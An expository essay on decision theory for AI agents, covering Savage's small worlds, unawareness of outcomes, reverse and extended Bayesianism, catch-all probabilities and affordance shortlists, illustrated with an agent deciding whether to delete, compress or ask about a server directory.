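# Predicting the consequences of AI decisions with incomplete options and imperfect models

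## The decision problem and where it breaks down

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. Statisticians, economists and philosophers developed most of it in the twentieth century for human decisions, and computer scientists later applied it to machines. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions of its own, such as running commands or sending messages. Like a person making a choice, it has to judge each action by its outcome before that outcome is known. So does the engineer who decides what the agent may do without permission. Both need a forecast of what each action would lead to and a way to choose based on that forecast.

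### The table and the rule

The usual way of laying out a choice comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) introduces it with an omelet. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and a sixth, still in its shell, may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage writes the three acts as rows and the two conditions of the egg as columns. Each cell gives what the cook ends up with, from a six-egg omelet down to no omelet and five wasted eggs. The columns are states, meaning ways the world might be that affect the result but that the chooser does not control. The cells hold outcomes, which Savage calls consequences.

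The same layout fits a routine job in which an AI agent has to free disk space on a company server. The agent has found an old directory, which it can delete, compress, or ask the owner about. The directory is unused with probability 0.95, and the billing department still needs it with probability 0.05. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good the company considers it. The numbers here are invented.

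| Action | Unused (0.95) | Needed (0.05) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Compress | 7 | −5 | 6.4 |
| Ask the owner | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The last column comes from weighting each utility in a row by the probability of its state and adding up:

EU(a) = P(s₁) · u(a, s₁) + P(s₂) · u(a, s₂) + …

Here *a* is an action, *s₁*, *s₂* and so on are the states, *P* is probability and *u* is utility. The expected utility of deleting is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5. The standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility, so the agent compresses.

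Deleting would have given the best result nineteen times out of twenty, but the rule still rejects it because of the twentieth. This is why the table includes utilities. *Planning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives an example of what happens without them. An agent whose only goal is to minimize the probability of injury in a car accident would never get into a car, walk down a sidewalk or even go to the ground floor of a building.

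The utilities are less arbitrary than they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual way of fixing them, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Offer the chooser a lottery between the best outcome and the worst, and find the odds at which she likes the lottery exactly as much as some middling outcome for certain. On a scale running from −100 to 10, asking the owner sits at 4, which is 104/110 of the way up. So whoever wrote that 4 has in effect said that the company would run a 5.5% risk of the billing disaster, and no more, to get a clean deletion instead of a question to the owner. One can put that to the company and see whether it agrees. (The zero point and the size of the unit mean nothing by themselves. Doubling every number in the table changes no choice.)

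The probabilities need checking too. Let *p* be the probability that billing needs the directory. Deleting is then worth 10 − 110*p*, compressing is worth 7 − 12*p*, and asking is worth 4. Deleting is best when *p* is below 3/98, or about 3.1%, asking is best above 25%, and compressing is best in between. An agent that estimates *p* at 2% when the true value is 5% will delete the directory and lose 1.9 units on average compared with compressing it. An agent that estimates 20% makes a much larger error but loses nothing, because compressing is the best action at both 5% and 20%. An error in *p* causes a loss only when a threshold lies between the estimate and the true value, and the agent usually can't check this because it doesn't know the true value.

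### Policies, models and rollouts

The table looks too rigid for real decisions in at least two ways, and Savage answers both. First, a cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, so he cannot fill in the cells. Savage adds states to the table. The egg is either good or rotten, and one rotten egg either spoils the omelet or doesn't, which makes four columns. The agent can do the same if it does not know whether the billing software opens compressed files.

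The other complaint is that one decision leads to another. If the omelet fails, the cook has to find something else for breakfast. Savage replies by adding the later choices to each row, so that "break into bowl" becomes "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Such a row is a policy, a rule that sets in advance which action to take in each situation that may come up. Choosing the policy counts as a single decision.

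"Ask the owner" is already a small policy, since the agent asks and then does what the owner says. Its value of 4 in both cases takes into account that owners take time to answer and a disk can fill up while the agent waits. If the agent could learn for free whether the directory was in use, it could delete an unused directory for 10 and settle for 4 otherwise. That averages 9.7, well above anything in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1967 theorem by Good that someone who maximizes expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on the decision.

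Savage's table requires the states in its columns to be independent of the actions in its rows, and often they are not. A smoker deciding whether to quit would naturally use the number of years she has left as the columns, but quitting changes their probabilities. One can avoid this problem by choosing less natural columns, such as how her body is disposed to react to smoke. Work on AI mostly assigns probabilities directly to outcomes instead, using a predictive model that takes the present situation and an action and forecasts what follows. The model can be an engineer's rule of thumb, a hand-written simulator, or a neural network that has learned from records. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 12.3*, set up planning this way, with a model that specifies the probable outcomes of actions and the associated rewards.

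In a planning program, a "state" is the current situation, such as "disk 97% full, directory compressed", which actions change, whereas Savage uses the word for a way the whole world might be, fixed once and for all. The textbook section *Decision Processes* accordingly defines a policy as a function from states to actions. A model that forecasts the next state can also forecast repeatedly, using each forecast as the new starting point, to produce a sequence called a rollout. In one such rollout, the agent deletes the directory, the month-end billing run fails, someone restores the files from backup, and the disk is full again.

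### Small worlds and large ones

Savage handles doubt about an act's effects by adding states (columns) to the decision table, and later choices by adding acts (rows). Neither reply has a natural stopping point. Savage himself notes that the proverb "Look before you leap", taken literally, would require a person to picture every possible policy for the rest of her life, in full detail, against every possible state of the world, and choose one now. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could come close to doing it. He adds that people cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way, when the states and acts are narrowed as far as is reasonable.

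Savage therefore adds a second proverb, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." In practice, he writes, people attack simple problems by confining their attention to a world small enough that they can apply "look before you leap" within it. A small world is a simplified description of a decision that lists every relevant state, action and outcome, as the disk-space table does. Savage admitted that he had no general rule for choosing small worlds and thought it might be a matter of judgment and experience.

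Later in the book, Savage tries to say what a good small world would look like. Each column of a small world combines many states of the large one, and each outcome is really a gamble. "Needed by billing" covers a department that reads the directory tonight and one that opens it once a year for an audit, and the −100 is an average over such cases. Savage found that a small world can satisfy all his conditions for consistent choice and still have the wrong probabilities. Suppose that two events are equally probable, but the prize on offer is worth three times as much to the chooser if the first event happens as it is if the second does. Anyone who works out her probabilities from her bets for that prize will get 0.75 and 0.25. Savage thought it unlikely that such a case would mislead anyone, but he could not find a usable test for it and called this "ground for caution".

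The economist Ken Binmore has argued for years that Savage meant his theory only for small worlds. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) compares people who apply it everywhere to people who do geometry as if the earth were flat, because Euclid's rules work well on a field but fail on a globe. Savage's son gives the same account of his father's intentions in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

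Binmore's main reason is that Savage's axioms require choices to be consistent with one another but don't require the beliefs behind them to be accurate. A gambler who feels lucky at roulette, and bets consistently on that feeling, violates none of them. On Binmore's reconstruction, the chooser arrives at good probabilities by considering every course that events might take and asking what she would believe after each. Her first answers will conflict, so she adjusts them until they are consistent. A single starting set of probabilities then summarizes them all, and Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) only reproduces the beliefs she has already worked out. She can finish this process only if she can foresee every piece of news that might reach her, which isn't always a reasonable demand. Isaac Newton, for example, could not have been expected to allow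 for a photon being in two places at once.

Savage's 1972 text mostly supports Binmore's reading but differs on what makes a world small. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the two proverbs to classify situations. A world is small if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and large if there are bridges one cannot cross until one gets to them. For Savage, a small world is a part of the large one that the chooser picks out, and he describes picking it out as crossing bridges as they come. On that view the theory can be applied to almost any problem, but how well it works depends on the small world chosen, and it is hard to see how the chooser could check that choice from within that small world. Binmore's point about surprises holds on either reading.

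*Decision Theory*, by Thoma, describes the philosopher James Joyce's standard for simplifying a decision problem, which is that a person may rely on a small-world table to the extent that she has good reason to believe the full problem would have the same solution. Thoma replies that this may be too strict, since a slightly worse choice can be worthwhile if it saves enough deliberation. That seems right for the disk-space example, where compressing and asking differ by 2.4 units. It is less reassuring when one of the table's cells might hold a catastrophe. Joyce's standard also requires some knowledge of the full problem, which the chooser lacks.

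### Three troubles with the table

The disk-space table can fail because something is missing from it, because its probabilities are wrong, or because nobody can compute a large enough table. These failures need different remedies, though people often call them all "uncertainty".

A decision table can leave out possibilities. Suppose the company is in a lawsuit, and a court has ordered it to keep certain files unchanged. There is a 0.02 probability that the directory is among them, in which case deleting or compressing it is worth −200 and asking is still worth 4. After we add this column and scale down the old probabilities so that the total remains 1, deleting is worth 0.4, compressing 2.3 and asking 4. Asking, which ranked last in the original table, is now the best action. Nothing in that table showed that the lawsuit was missing, because its probabilities already added up to 1. Savage's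 method of adding states works only for questions that somebody has thought of. Not having thought of a possibility at all, which is called unawareness, is different from thinking it improbable. Actions can be missing from the table too. Perhaps the agent could have moved the directory to cheaper storage.

Wrong probabilities are a problem even in a complete table. Suppose the 0.05 comes from a log of twenty old directories, one of which turned out to be in use. The chance of finding exactly one in use among twenty is 38% if the true rate is 5%, and 27% if it is either 2% or 10%. The log is therefore weak evidence for choosing between these rates, yet the agent should delete at 2% and compress at 10%. The agent must also judge whether the log applies to this directory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer who has excellent weather statistics for the region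 but still has to judge whether they fit the day of her climb.

In chess, the player lacks only computation. Binmore says a game is a small world almost by definition, because its rules fix every position and every legal move. Savage nevertheless picked chess as an example of what people cannot plan. Both are right, because a player knows what would go in the table but cannot write it all out. The table for the server job also soon becomes too large to write out. If the agent has three actions at each step and observes one of two things after each, there are 3¹⁵ policies over four steps, about 14 million, and more than 600 trillion over five. The agent therefore has to decide which futures to examine, normally by running a limited number of rollouts, and that selection limits how good its choice can be.

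Fixing one of these problems tends to make another worse. If a team adds the lawsuit to its table, it has to estimate a probability for it, probably from far fewer records than it has for old directories. Each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of columns, so ten questions produce 1,024 columns. If the team then trims the table until the agent can work through it, the table is missing possibilities again, and someone has to decide which ones the agent can do without.

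## Outcomes that nobody has listed

Savage's theory starts from a finished list of states. It therefore offers little guidance on what to do when somebody notices that the list is too short, as with the lawsuit missing from the disk-space table, or on how to act before anyone has noticed. Economists and computer scientists have worked on both problems for some time, and philosophers more recently.

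### Unawareness and doubt

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. She can be unaware of it because she lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't occur to her. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the climate played no part in the decision, because few people yet knew that burning coal could change it. In another of their examples, a conservationist considers releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She knows what moths and pests are, but doesn't think to ask whether the moth might become a pest itself. Steele and Stefánsson draw no sharp line between these cases, since the possibility is missing from the decision table in both. AI agents are probably more often in the conservationist's position. For example,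 a language model that can explain what a legal hold is may still clear a disk without considering whether one applies.

Bets show the difference between being unaware of an outcome and giving it a low probability. Someone who gives a legal hold a probability of one in a million would pay almost nothing for a ticket that wins if there is a hold, and almost the full prize for a ticket that wins if there isn't. Someone who has never thought of legal holds has no price for either ticket. Piermont (2021) notes in *Unforeseen Evidence* that the opposite of an unforeseen event is also unforeseen. The difference matters when evidence arrives. If an agent finds a lawyer's letter that is ten thousand times more likely to exist when there is a hold, Bayes' rule raises a prior of one in a million to about one in a hundred, but an agent that has never thought of holds has no prior to update.

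A list of possible outcomes can grow in two ways. *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2022) distinguishes expansion, which means recognizing a further value of a variable one already had in mind, from refinement, which means recognizing a new variable. Steele and Stefánsson's book illustrates both with a tenant deciding whether to buy a home. She has considered that her rent may go up or stay the same. Her list expands when she realizes that the landlord might sell the apartment. Realizing that interest rates might rise refines the list by splitting each existing possibility in two.

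In the disk-space example, the agent's variable is who still needs the directory, with the values "nobody" and "billing". Adding "the lawyers" is an expansion. Adding the question of whether a backup exists is a refinement, which turns two columns into four. But the classification partly depends on how one describes the problem. Billing might need a directory that the lawyers are also holding, and an agent that treats the hold as a separate yes-or-no question has refined its list instead of expanding it. This matters for the rules that follow, because de Canson (2024) reports in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that Anna Mahtani, Richard Pettigrew and Joe Roussos all find that whether the best-known one works depends on how one represents the growth in awareness.

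### Making room for a new column

That rule comes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who published it in 2013 under the name of reverse Bayesianism. Under Bayes' rule, evidence strikes possibilities off a list and the survivors keep their probability ratios. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the list gets longer and the old entries keep theirs. If *A* and *B* are two old possibilities, *P₀* is probability before the discovery and *P₁* is probability after it, then

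P₁(A) / P₁(B) = P₀(A) / P₀(B)

Suppose the agent learns that the company's lawyers may be holding the directory for a court case, and assigns this a probability of 0.04. The hold is milder than the court order considered earlier. The lawyers need the contents but don't mind if the agent compresses them, so compressing is worth 7, as it is for an unused directory, while deleting is worth −150. The agent divides the remaining 0.96 between the two old columns in their old ratio of 19 to 1.

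| Action | Unused (0.912) | Needed by billing (0.048) | Held for a case (0.04) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −100 | −150 | −1.68 |
| Compress | 7 | −5 | 7 | 6.42 |
| Ask the owner | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

The last column follows from the old values. If *q* is the probability of the new possibility, each action's expected utility becomes (1 − *q*) times its old value plus *q* times its utility in the new column. For deleting, that is 0.96 × 4.5 − 0.04 × 150 = −1.68. Deleting used to rank above asking and is now the only action with a negative value. Compressing is still close to its old value of 6.4, so the agent still chooses it.

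Reverse Bayesianism doesn't supply *q*. That matters little here, because compressing is the best action at any value of *q*. Under the stricter court order, where compressing also carries a loss of 200, asking becomes better than compressing once *q* exceeds about 1.2%, so the agent would need a fairly accurate probability for something it has only just heard of.

The main objection to reverse Bayesianism is that hearing of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Piermont describes a card player whose opponent makes moves that make no sense under the rules, and who concludes that the opponent is probably irrational. Then he discovers that the game has two variants. He hasn't been told either variant's rules or anything about the opponent, but he should now think it much more likely that the opponent is playing sensibly by different rules. The ratio between the probabilities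 of "rational" and "irrational" has to change, even though both were on his list from the start. De Canson names Mahtani, as well as Steele and Stefánsson, among the philosophers who reject reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson accept that a growth in awareness can have "radical and unpredictable effects" on what a person believes.

The same thing can happen on the server. The agent might learn about legal holds by discovering that the lawyers' directories had also looked abandoned, with nobody opening them for a year. Looking abandoned would then be weaker evidence that a directory is unused than the agent had supposed, for billing's directories as well as the lawyers'. If billing's share of the old cases doubles from 5% to 10%, deleting falls to about −7 and compressing to 5.8. Asking becomes the best option only if that share passes 26%, but the margin is this wide only because compressing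 happened to be well ahead.

Piermont's own rule, extended Bayesianism, applies when a person becomes aware of something and learns something about it at the same time. She first spreads her old probabilities over the finer list of possibilities in any way that keeps the old totals, and then applies Bayes' rule to what she has learned. In his example, a patient thinks that he has disease A with probability 1/2, B with 1/4 or C with 1/4. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants and that tests have ruled out the second. If the patient splits C evenly between its variants, his probabilities become 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A is still twice as probable as B, as it should be, because the doctor ruled out no part of either. In general, the ratio between two old possibilities may change only when the evidence rules out part of one of them. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case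 in which the evidence rules out nothing.

The rule doesn't require an even split, however. Depending on how the patient divides C, the probability of A can be anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3. The split can also change what an agent should do. Suppose the agent realizes that billing might use a directory either every month or once a year for an audit, and then learns that no monthly job reads this one. It has to divide the old 0.05 between monthly and yearly use, and extended Bayesianism permits any split. If yearly use gets less than 60% of the total, the remaining risk falls below the 3.1% threshold and the agent should delete the directory. If yearly use gets more, the agent should compress it.

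The rule barely constrains the agent's new probabilities when the discovery is an entirely new variable. Suppose the agent learns that the server records when each directory was last read, which it had never considered, and that this one was read yesterday. "Unused" and "needed by billing" are each partly compatible with that date, and the agent's old beliefs don't include anything about how dates relate to use. Extended Bayesianism then allows almost any new probabilities for the two, as long as anything that had probability zero keeps it. Piermont calls this kind of discovery a paradigm shift and thinks it is appropriate for the rule to leave the probabilities so open. That seems right, but the agent must then learn the connection elsewhere, for instance from other servers where it can compare dates with use.

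### A column for everything else

These rules apply after the agent discovers a new possibility. The obvious precaution beforehand is to include a catch-all, a last column headed "something not on this list". Every discovery is then a refinement, because the agent takes the new column's probability out of the catch-all and can leave the other columns alone. The catch-all also limits how much probability the discovery alone can justify. If an agent had 2.4% in its catch-all and now gives the legal hold 4%, merely hearing of holds can't justify the excess. The agent must also have learned something else, perhaps that the company is in court, and it should check what else that news affects.

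Philosophers disagree about whether a catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson grant that people often have opinions about very abstract propositions, and they think wiser people routinely do. But they reject a catch-all that stands for *all* the other ways the world might be. To understand it, a person would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, so that she could subtract the ones on her list, and by assumption she has no such grasp. They prefer to say that her probabilities cover only the possibilities she is aware of, and that she moves to a larger set when she becomes aware of more.

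De Canson defends the catch-all against a related argument that she finds throughout the literature. According to this argument, nobody understands the content of a catch-all, so nobody can tell how it relates to the evidence and thus give it a probability on any principled basis, and one shouldn't use propositions that can't be given such a probability.

Her reply is that people can know a good deal about a proposition without knowing its content, so they can have evidence about the catch-all itself. Someone who has received a wrapped book might be able to think of only two kinds of book, novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient can see that "something else" is quite likely without being able to name a third kind. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories her predecessors had to abandon has a reason to expect that the true theory is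 one nobody has yet formulated.

De Canson also doubts that anyone can say what it is to understand a proposition in the required sense. It can't require listing all the instances, since nobody can list all novels either. If recognizing an instance were enough, the recipient would count as understanding "neither a novel nor poetry", because they would recognize such a book. It is often no easier to assign probabilities to ordinary propositions. A layperson who hears that the two candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands neither, and may have no idea which is more probable. Excluding propositions because their probabilities are hard to assign would rule out much of what people use probability for.

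*On Algebra Relativisation* (de Canson) examines what happens without a catch-all. If a moviegoer can name only comedies and thrillers, and her probabilities cover only what she can name, then "comedy or thriller" has probability 1. By the usual theory, she should be willing to bet her life on it, which de Canson calls "patently absurd". Likewise, if the disk-space agent has only its original two columns, for the directory being unused or needed by billing, it should accept any bet that gains the company a cent in those two cases and bankrupts it in all others.

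Steele and Stefánsson partly answer this, because their book allows a "subjective catch-all" for someone who suspects that she has left something out. De Canson notes that this is in tension with an earlier paper of theirs, which ruled out catch-alls on the ground that nobody can articulate them. It also doesn't cover the moviegoer who has forgotten other genres and suspects nothing. Steele and Stefánsson would describe her without a catch-all, but de Canson would include one, because the moviegoer doesn't believe that other genres are impossible, and what people take to be possible should guide their choices. Steele and Stefánsson's description may well be more accurate for predicting what a forgetful person will do, but de Canson's is the better guide for designing an agent, since an agent needs the protection most when it suspects nothing. However, her examples show only that a catch-all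 can sometimes have a well-founded probability.

### How probable is the unlisted?

One source of such a probability is a record of past surprises. Biologists face the same problem when they collect specimens and want to know the chance that the next one belongs to a species they haven't seen. The economist Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows how to read the statisticians' rules for this problem as the beliefs of a person who maximizes expected utility. The oldest of them, which Augustus De Morgan published in 1838, puts the chance that the next case is of a new kind at 1/(*n* + 1) after *n* cases. A later version adds a parameter θ (theta), greater than zero, for how common new kinds are:

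P(new kind) = θ / (θ + n)

In one model, an urn holds a black ball of weight θ. Whoever draws the black ball puts it back and adds a ball of a new color. Whoever draws a colored ball puts it back and adds another of the same color. New colors therefore become less likely as the urn fills, but never impossible.

Suppose the agent has done 40 clean-up jobs and sorts them by the kind of use it found for the directory. With θ = 1, the chance that the next job involves a new kind is 1/41, or 2.4%. With θ = 5 it is 11%. Schipper derives θ from a person's bets. After one job, someone with θ = 1 thinks the chance that the second is of a new kind is 1/2, while someone with θ = 5 thinks it is 5/6. The agent's record also helps in choosing θ, because the expected number of different kinds in 40 jobs is about 4.3 with θ = 1 and about 11.4 with θ = 5. An agent that has already met eleven kinds should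 therefore use a chance close to 11%.

A more general rule allows past surprises to count directly:

P(new kind) = (θ + αk) / (θ + n)

Here *k* is the number of kinds met so far and α (alpha) is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, an agent that has met two kinds in 40 jobs puts the chance of a new one at 4.9%, while one that has met twenty puts it at 27%. Schipper proves that all three rules satisfy reverse Bayesianism, which means that discovering a new kind doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the known kinds.

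The rules depend on the conditions of sampling staying the same. Anyone who uses them must assume that a familiar case followed by a new one is exactly as likely as the reverse order. An agent that moves from one company's servers to another's therefore can't use the rules to predict from its 40 earlier jobs what will happen on the new servers. The count also depends on how finely the agent sorts its cases, and with fine enough sorting every job is the first of its kind. Finally, a surprise is recorded only if somebody notices it. If the agent deleted a directory in March that the auditors will ask for in December, the job looks like a success until then.

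### What is the unlisted worth?

Even with a good probability for the catch-all, the agent still lacks its utilities, and the species rules can't supply them. As Schipper says, beliefs of this kind concern only whether something new occurs, not what it is like. A biologist often needs only that probability, but the agent also needs three utilities, one each for deleting, compressing and asking, because an unlisted use of the directory might affect them very differently.

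The agent can at least work out which numbers would change its choice. If the catch-all has probability 1/41 and the original two columns share the other 40/41, the listed outcomes favor compressing over asking by 2.4 × 40/41 units. Asking becomes the better action only if it is worth over 96 units more than compressing, on average, in the unlisted cases. That is nearly as much as the loss when the agent deletes a directory that billing needs. Someone who knows the company might be able to judge whether the typical surprise is that bad, even though she can't predict what it will be.

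This calculation also works backwards. Suppose a manager agrees with every number in the two original columns and with the 1/41, but still insists that the agent ask. Her choice is consistent, and it shows that she puts the difference in the catch-all above 96. Steele and Stefánsson make the same point about a person who would prefer having a child under every circumstance she can list but decides against it. They add that this only uncovers a value the person already has. It doesn't help someone who is trying to arrive at one.

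Their example comes from the philosopher Laurie Paul, who argues that nobody can choose rationally whether to become a parent, because only parents know what it is like. Steele and Stefánsson reply that a person can ask how she would value the outcome if she were more aware and otherwise unchanged. She will usually have several answers in mind, so she weights each by its probability:

v(outcome) = P(v₁) · v₁(outcome) + P(v₂) · v₂(outcome) + …

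Here *v₁*, *v₂* and so on are the valuations she might have later. The formula assumes that she expects to become more aware without her judgment getting worse in some other way, that her probabilities for the events stay the same, and that she doesn't mind which valuation she ends up with. They concede that the principle behind the formula may rarely apply.

The team that reviewed the agent's earlier surprises is the natural stand-in for a more aware version of the agent. Suppose the team expects an unlisted use to be either harmless, so that compressing is worth 7, or as bad as the strict court order, at −200, while asking is worth 4 either way. Compressing is then still the best choice unless about 48% of surprises are bad. But the answer depends heavily on the worst case the team has imagined. If a bad surprise is worth −20,000 instead of −200, asking becomes better when only one surprise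 in two hundred is bad. A record of 40 jobs is too short to rule out that rate, and past surprises put no limit on how bad the next one can be.

### When a short list is good enough

Sometimes the unlisted outcomes don't matter. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, the economists Grant and Quiggin (2008) compare a decision-maker who knows only some of the relevant facts and options (a "small world") with one who knows them all. They find two conditions that together guarantee that the best action in the small world is also part of the best plan in the full one.

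The first concerns utility. It must be possible to separate the total into a part *L*, which depends only on the listed events and choices, and a part *U*, which depends only on the unlisted ones, so that

total = L + U + k · L · U

for some constant *k*. The second condition is that the listed events are statistically independent of the unlisted ones. When *k* is zero, the first condition is enough by itself, because the unlisted part adds the same amount to every listed action. When *k* is not zero, one can rewrite the formula as 1 + *k* · total = (1 + *k*L)(1 + *k*U). Grant and Quiggin require both brackets to be positive. The unlisted part then stretches or shrinks the differences between the listed actions without reversing any of them, and independence ensures that it does so equally in every column. Grant and Quiggin's example of such a utility is a person who cares only about money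 and whose attitude to a given gamble does not depend on how rich she is.

A power cut that the agent has never considered passes this test. If it has a probability of 10% and the company loses 30 units whatever happens to the directory, it lowers every row by 3 units, and the agent can ignore it. The time of the month might fail the test. Suppose the team chose its utilities for an ordinary day, and every gain or loss involving the directory is seven times as large at the end of the month. If billing's need for the directory doesn't depend on the date, this multiplies all the differences between actions by the same factor on average, and compressing is still best. But billing is likely to need its directories at the month's end. In the extreme case, where every needed directory turns up at the month's end and every unused one on an ordinary day, independence fails and asking is the better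 action. Compared with asking, compressing gains 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 units on the unused directories and loses 0.05 × 9 × 7 = 3.15 on the needed ones.

The legal hold fails the first condition. Without a hold, deleting a directory that billing doesn't need is 3 units better than compressing it, but with a hold it is 157 units worse. The difference between compressing and asking is 3 either way, so the hold doesn't scale both differences by a common factor. But the agent made the right choice without knowing about the mild hold, because compressing is best with or without it. Grant and Quiggin's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a small world that fails them can still give the right answer, though it gives the wrong one under the strict court order.

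Grant and Quiggin call the conditions "quite stringent". They point out that an adviser who tells the decision-maker about further possibilities may improve her choice if the conditions fail, but only gives her more to compute if they hold. She can't check for herself whether the conditions hold for a factor she hasn't thought of, and in their logical framework she can't even know for certain that such a factor exists. She can infer from past discoveries that her list is probably incomplete, and Grant and Quiggin suggest that she might then supplement expected utility with rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle.

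A reasonable rule of thumb is for the agent to consider how much each action's result depends on who else might have an interest in the directory. Deleting it would be bad for almost any user the agent has failed to list. Compressing it would be bad only for users who need the files unchanged or can't open them compressed. The result of asking the owner hardly depends on the unlisted users, provided the owner knows who they are.

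## How candidate actions are proposed and their effects predicted

The disk-space agent had only three actions because someone had listed them in a table. A real agent with server access can type any command, and an email agent can send any message, so neither can check every possible action. Such agents usually propose a few candidate actions, predict the result of each, score the results, and take the action with the best score. The scores can come from a list of utilities like the company's, a function learned from past results, or a language model that grades the predicted results. Good scoring can't make up for leaving the best action out of the candidates or predicting its result wrongly.

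### Drawing a few candidates

A learned policy usually gives every action a probability, so a program can draw candidate actions from it repeatedly. Sampled MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2021, drew a fixed number of actions from its policy, searched only among those, and then adjusted the policy to propose the successful ones more often. Its predecessor, MuZero, considered every legal move when it planned. That is feasible in Go, which never has more than 362 legal moves, but not for a robot arm, whose joints can turn by any amount.

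An agent built on a language model can do the same with text. It gives the model a description of the situation and asks for a command, as many times as it can afford. If the model suggests a particular action with probability *r* on each draw, and the draws are independent, the chance that *m* draws all miss it is

P(missed) = (1 − r)ᵐ

An action that the model suggests 2% of the time has a 36% chance of not appearing in 50 draws. Suppose that action is moving the directory to cheaper storage, which is worth 9 whether or not billing needs the files. Compressing, the best action in the original table, is worth 6.4. An agent that misses the better action and compresses instead loses 2.6 units, so the average loss with 50 draws is about 0.95. With only five draws, the agent would miss the better action 90% of the time, and it would need 149 draws to bring the chance of a miss below 5%.

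The agent can't tell that this has happened, because the candidates it did draw look like a normal set of options. Training can also make the gap permanent, since the agent can't learn that an action works if it never draws it. Asking the model for one list of ten different actions avoids drawing "compress" forty times, but the items on the list aren't independent draws, so the formula no longer applies. The only way to find out how often such a list omits a good action is to test it on jobs where the good actions are already known.

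### Shortlists based on what actions are for

One can also narrow the choice to actions that would work. The psychologist James Gibson used the word affordances for the possibilities for action that an environment offers. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) define affordances precisely in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. Each action has an intent, which is a probability distribution over the courses of events the action is supposed to produce. The action is an affordance in a given situation if that distribution is close enough to what would really happen. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when it is across the room. On the server, compressing a directory to save space is an affordance if the directory holds text logs, but not if it holds videos, which are already compressed.

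A partial model makes predictions only for some actions or only about some parts of the situation. A program that plans with affordances needs predictions only for the actions on its shortlist, which can greatly reduce the search. Suppose each step has 20 possible actions, 4 of them affordances, and exactly one sequence of five actions completes the task. A program that tries sequences at random needs an average of 20⁵ (3.2 million) attempts if it draws from all 20 actions, but 4⁵ (1,024) if it draws only from the affordances. If the task requires an action that isn't on the shortlist, however, a program limited to the shortlist never succeeds.

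Khetarpal and colleagues propose to reserve a small share of the draws for actions outside the shortlist. With a 10% share, the number of attempts rises from 1,024 to about 1,730, but a task with one action missing from the shortlist takes about 62,000 attempts instead of being impossible. They also prove that a program can adapt the share as it goes and need at most *e*(2*L* + 3) times as many attempts as it would with the best share for each task, where *L* is the number of steps and *e* is about 2.72. For five steps the factor is 35, which is small compared with the more than 3,000-fold reduction in attempts from using the shortlist.

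This does for actions roughly what a catch-all does for outcomes, with the advantage that the program can draw an action from outside the shortlist and try it. However, the proof assumes that a complete list of actions exists somewhere, and the server agent doesn't have one. Its closest substitute is probably to ask the language model again in different words or with more randomness, which gives no guarantee.

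The experiments tested the shortlist without this correction. A simulated robot arm had to move colored blocks close together on a table, and a language model predicted the result of each move. In one version, the program planned only with moves the language model had first listed as possible, while in the other it planned with any move. Each version had a budget of four simulated searches, and the results are averages over four runs.

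With three blocks, the program without a shortlist never found a rewarding state in its searches and had not finished after ten steps. It finished in five steps with the language model's shortlist, and in two with a correct shortlist from hand-written rules. Only the correct shortlist saved computation, taking 16 calls to the model, compared with 43 for the language model's shortlist and 40 for no shortlist. With seven blocks, the language model's shortlist still raised the average score from −0.84 to 0.21, but the results varied widely between runs.

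Four runs of one task are weak evidence, but the gap between the language model's shortlist and the correct one suggests that the difficulty lies in choosing the shortlist. In a separate test, Khetarpal and colleagues gave the program a perfect simulator and varied only the shortlist's accuracy. Errors in the shortlist led to what they call "catastrophic failures" even though every prediction was right.

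A shortlist of affordances can also include unsafe actions, because an affordance only has to achieve the stated intent. Block-stacking doesn't show this limitation. Compressing a directory to free space works just as well when a court has ordered the company to keep the files unchanged. The definition would allow someone to add "and breaks no court order" to the intent, but only if they had thought of court orders.

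### What the prediction contains

The agent then needs a forecast for each candidate action, and forecasts vary widely in what they include. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for several things, including models of how a system changes, video generators, and learned simulators. It adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. How much it can leave out depends on how the agent will use it.

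The most direct kind of model takes the present state *s* and an action *a*, and returns a probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) for each possible next state *s′*. For compressing the directory, it might return "more space, no complaints" with probability 0.95 and "more space, billing run delayed" with probability 0.05. The company can then apply whatever utilities it likes. With the values from the original table, 7 and −5, compressing has an expected utility of 6.4.

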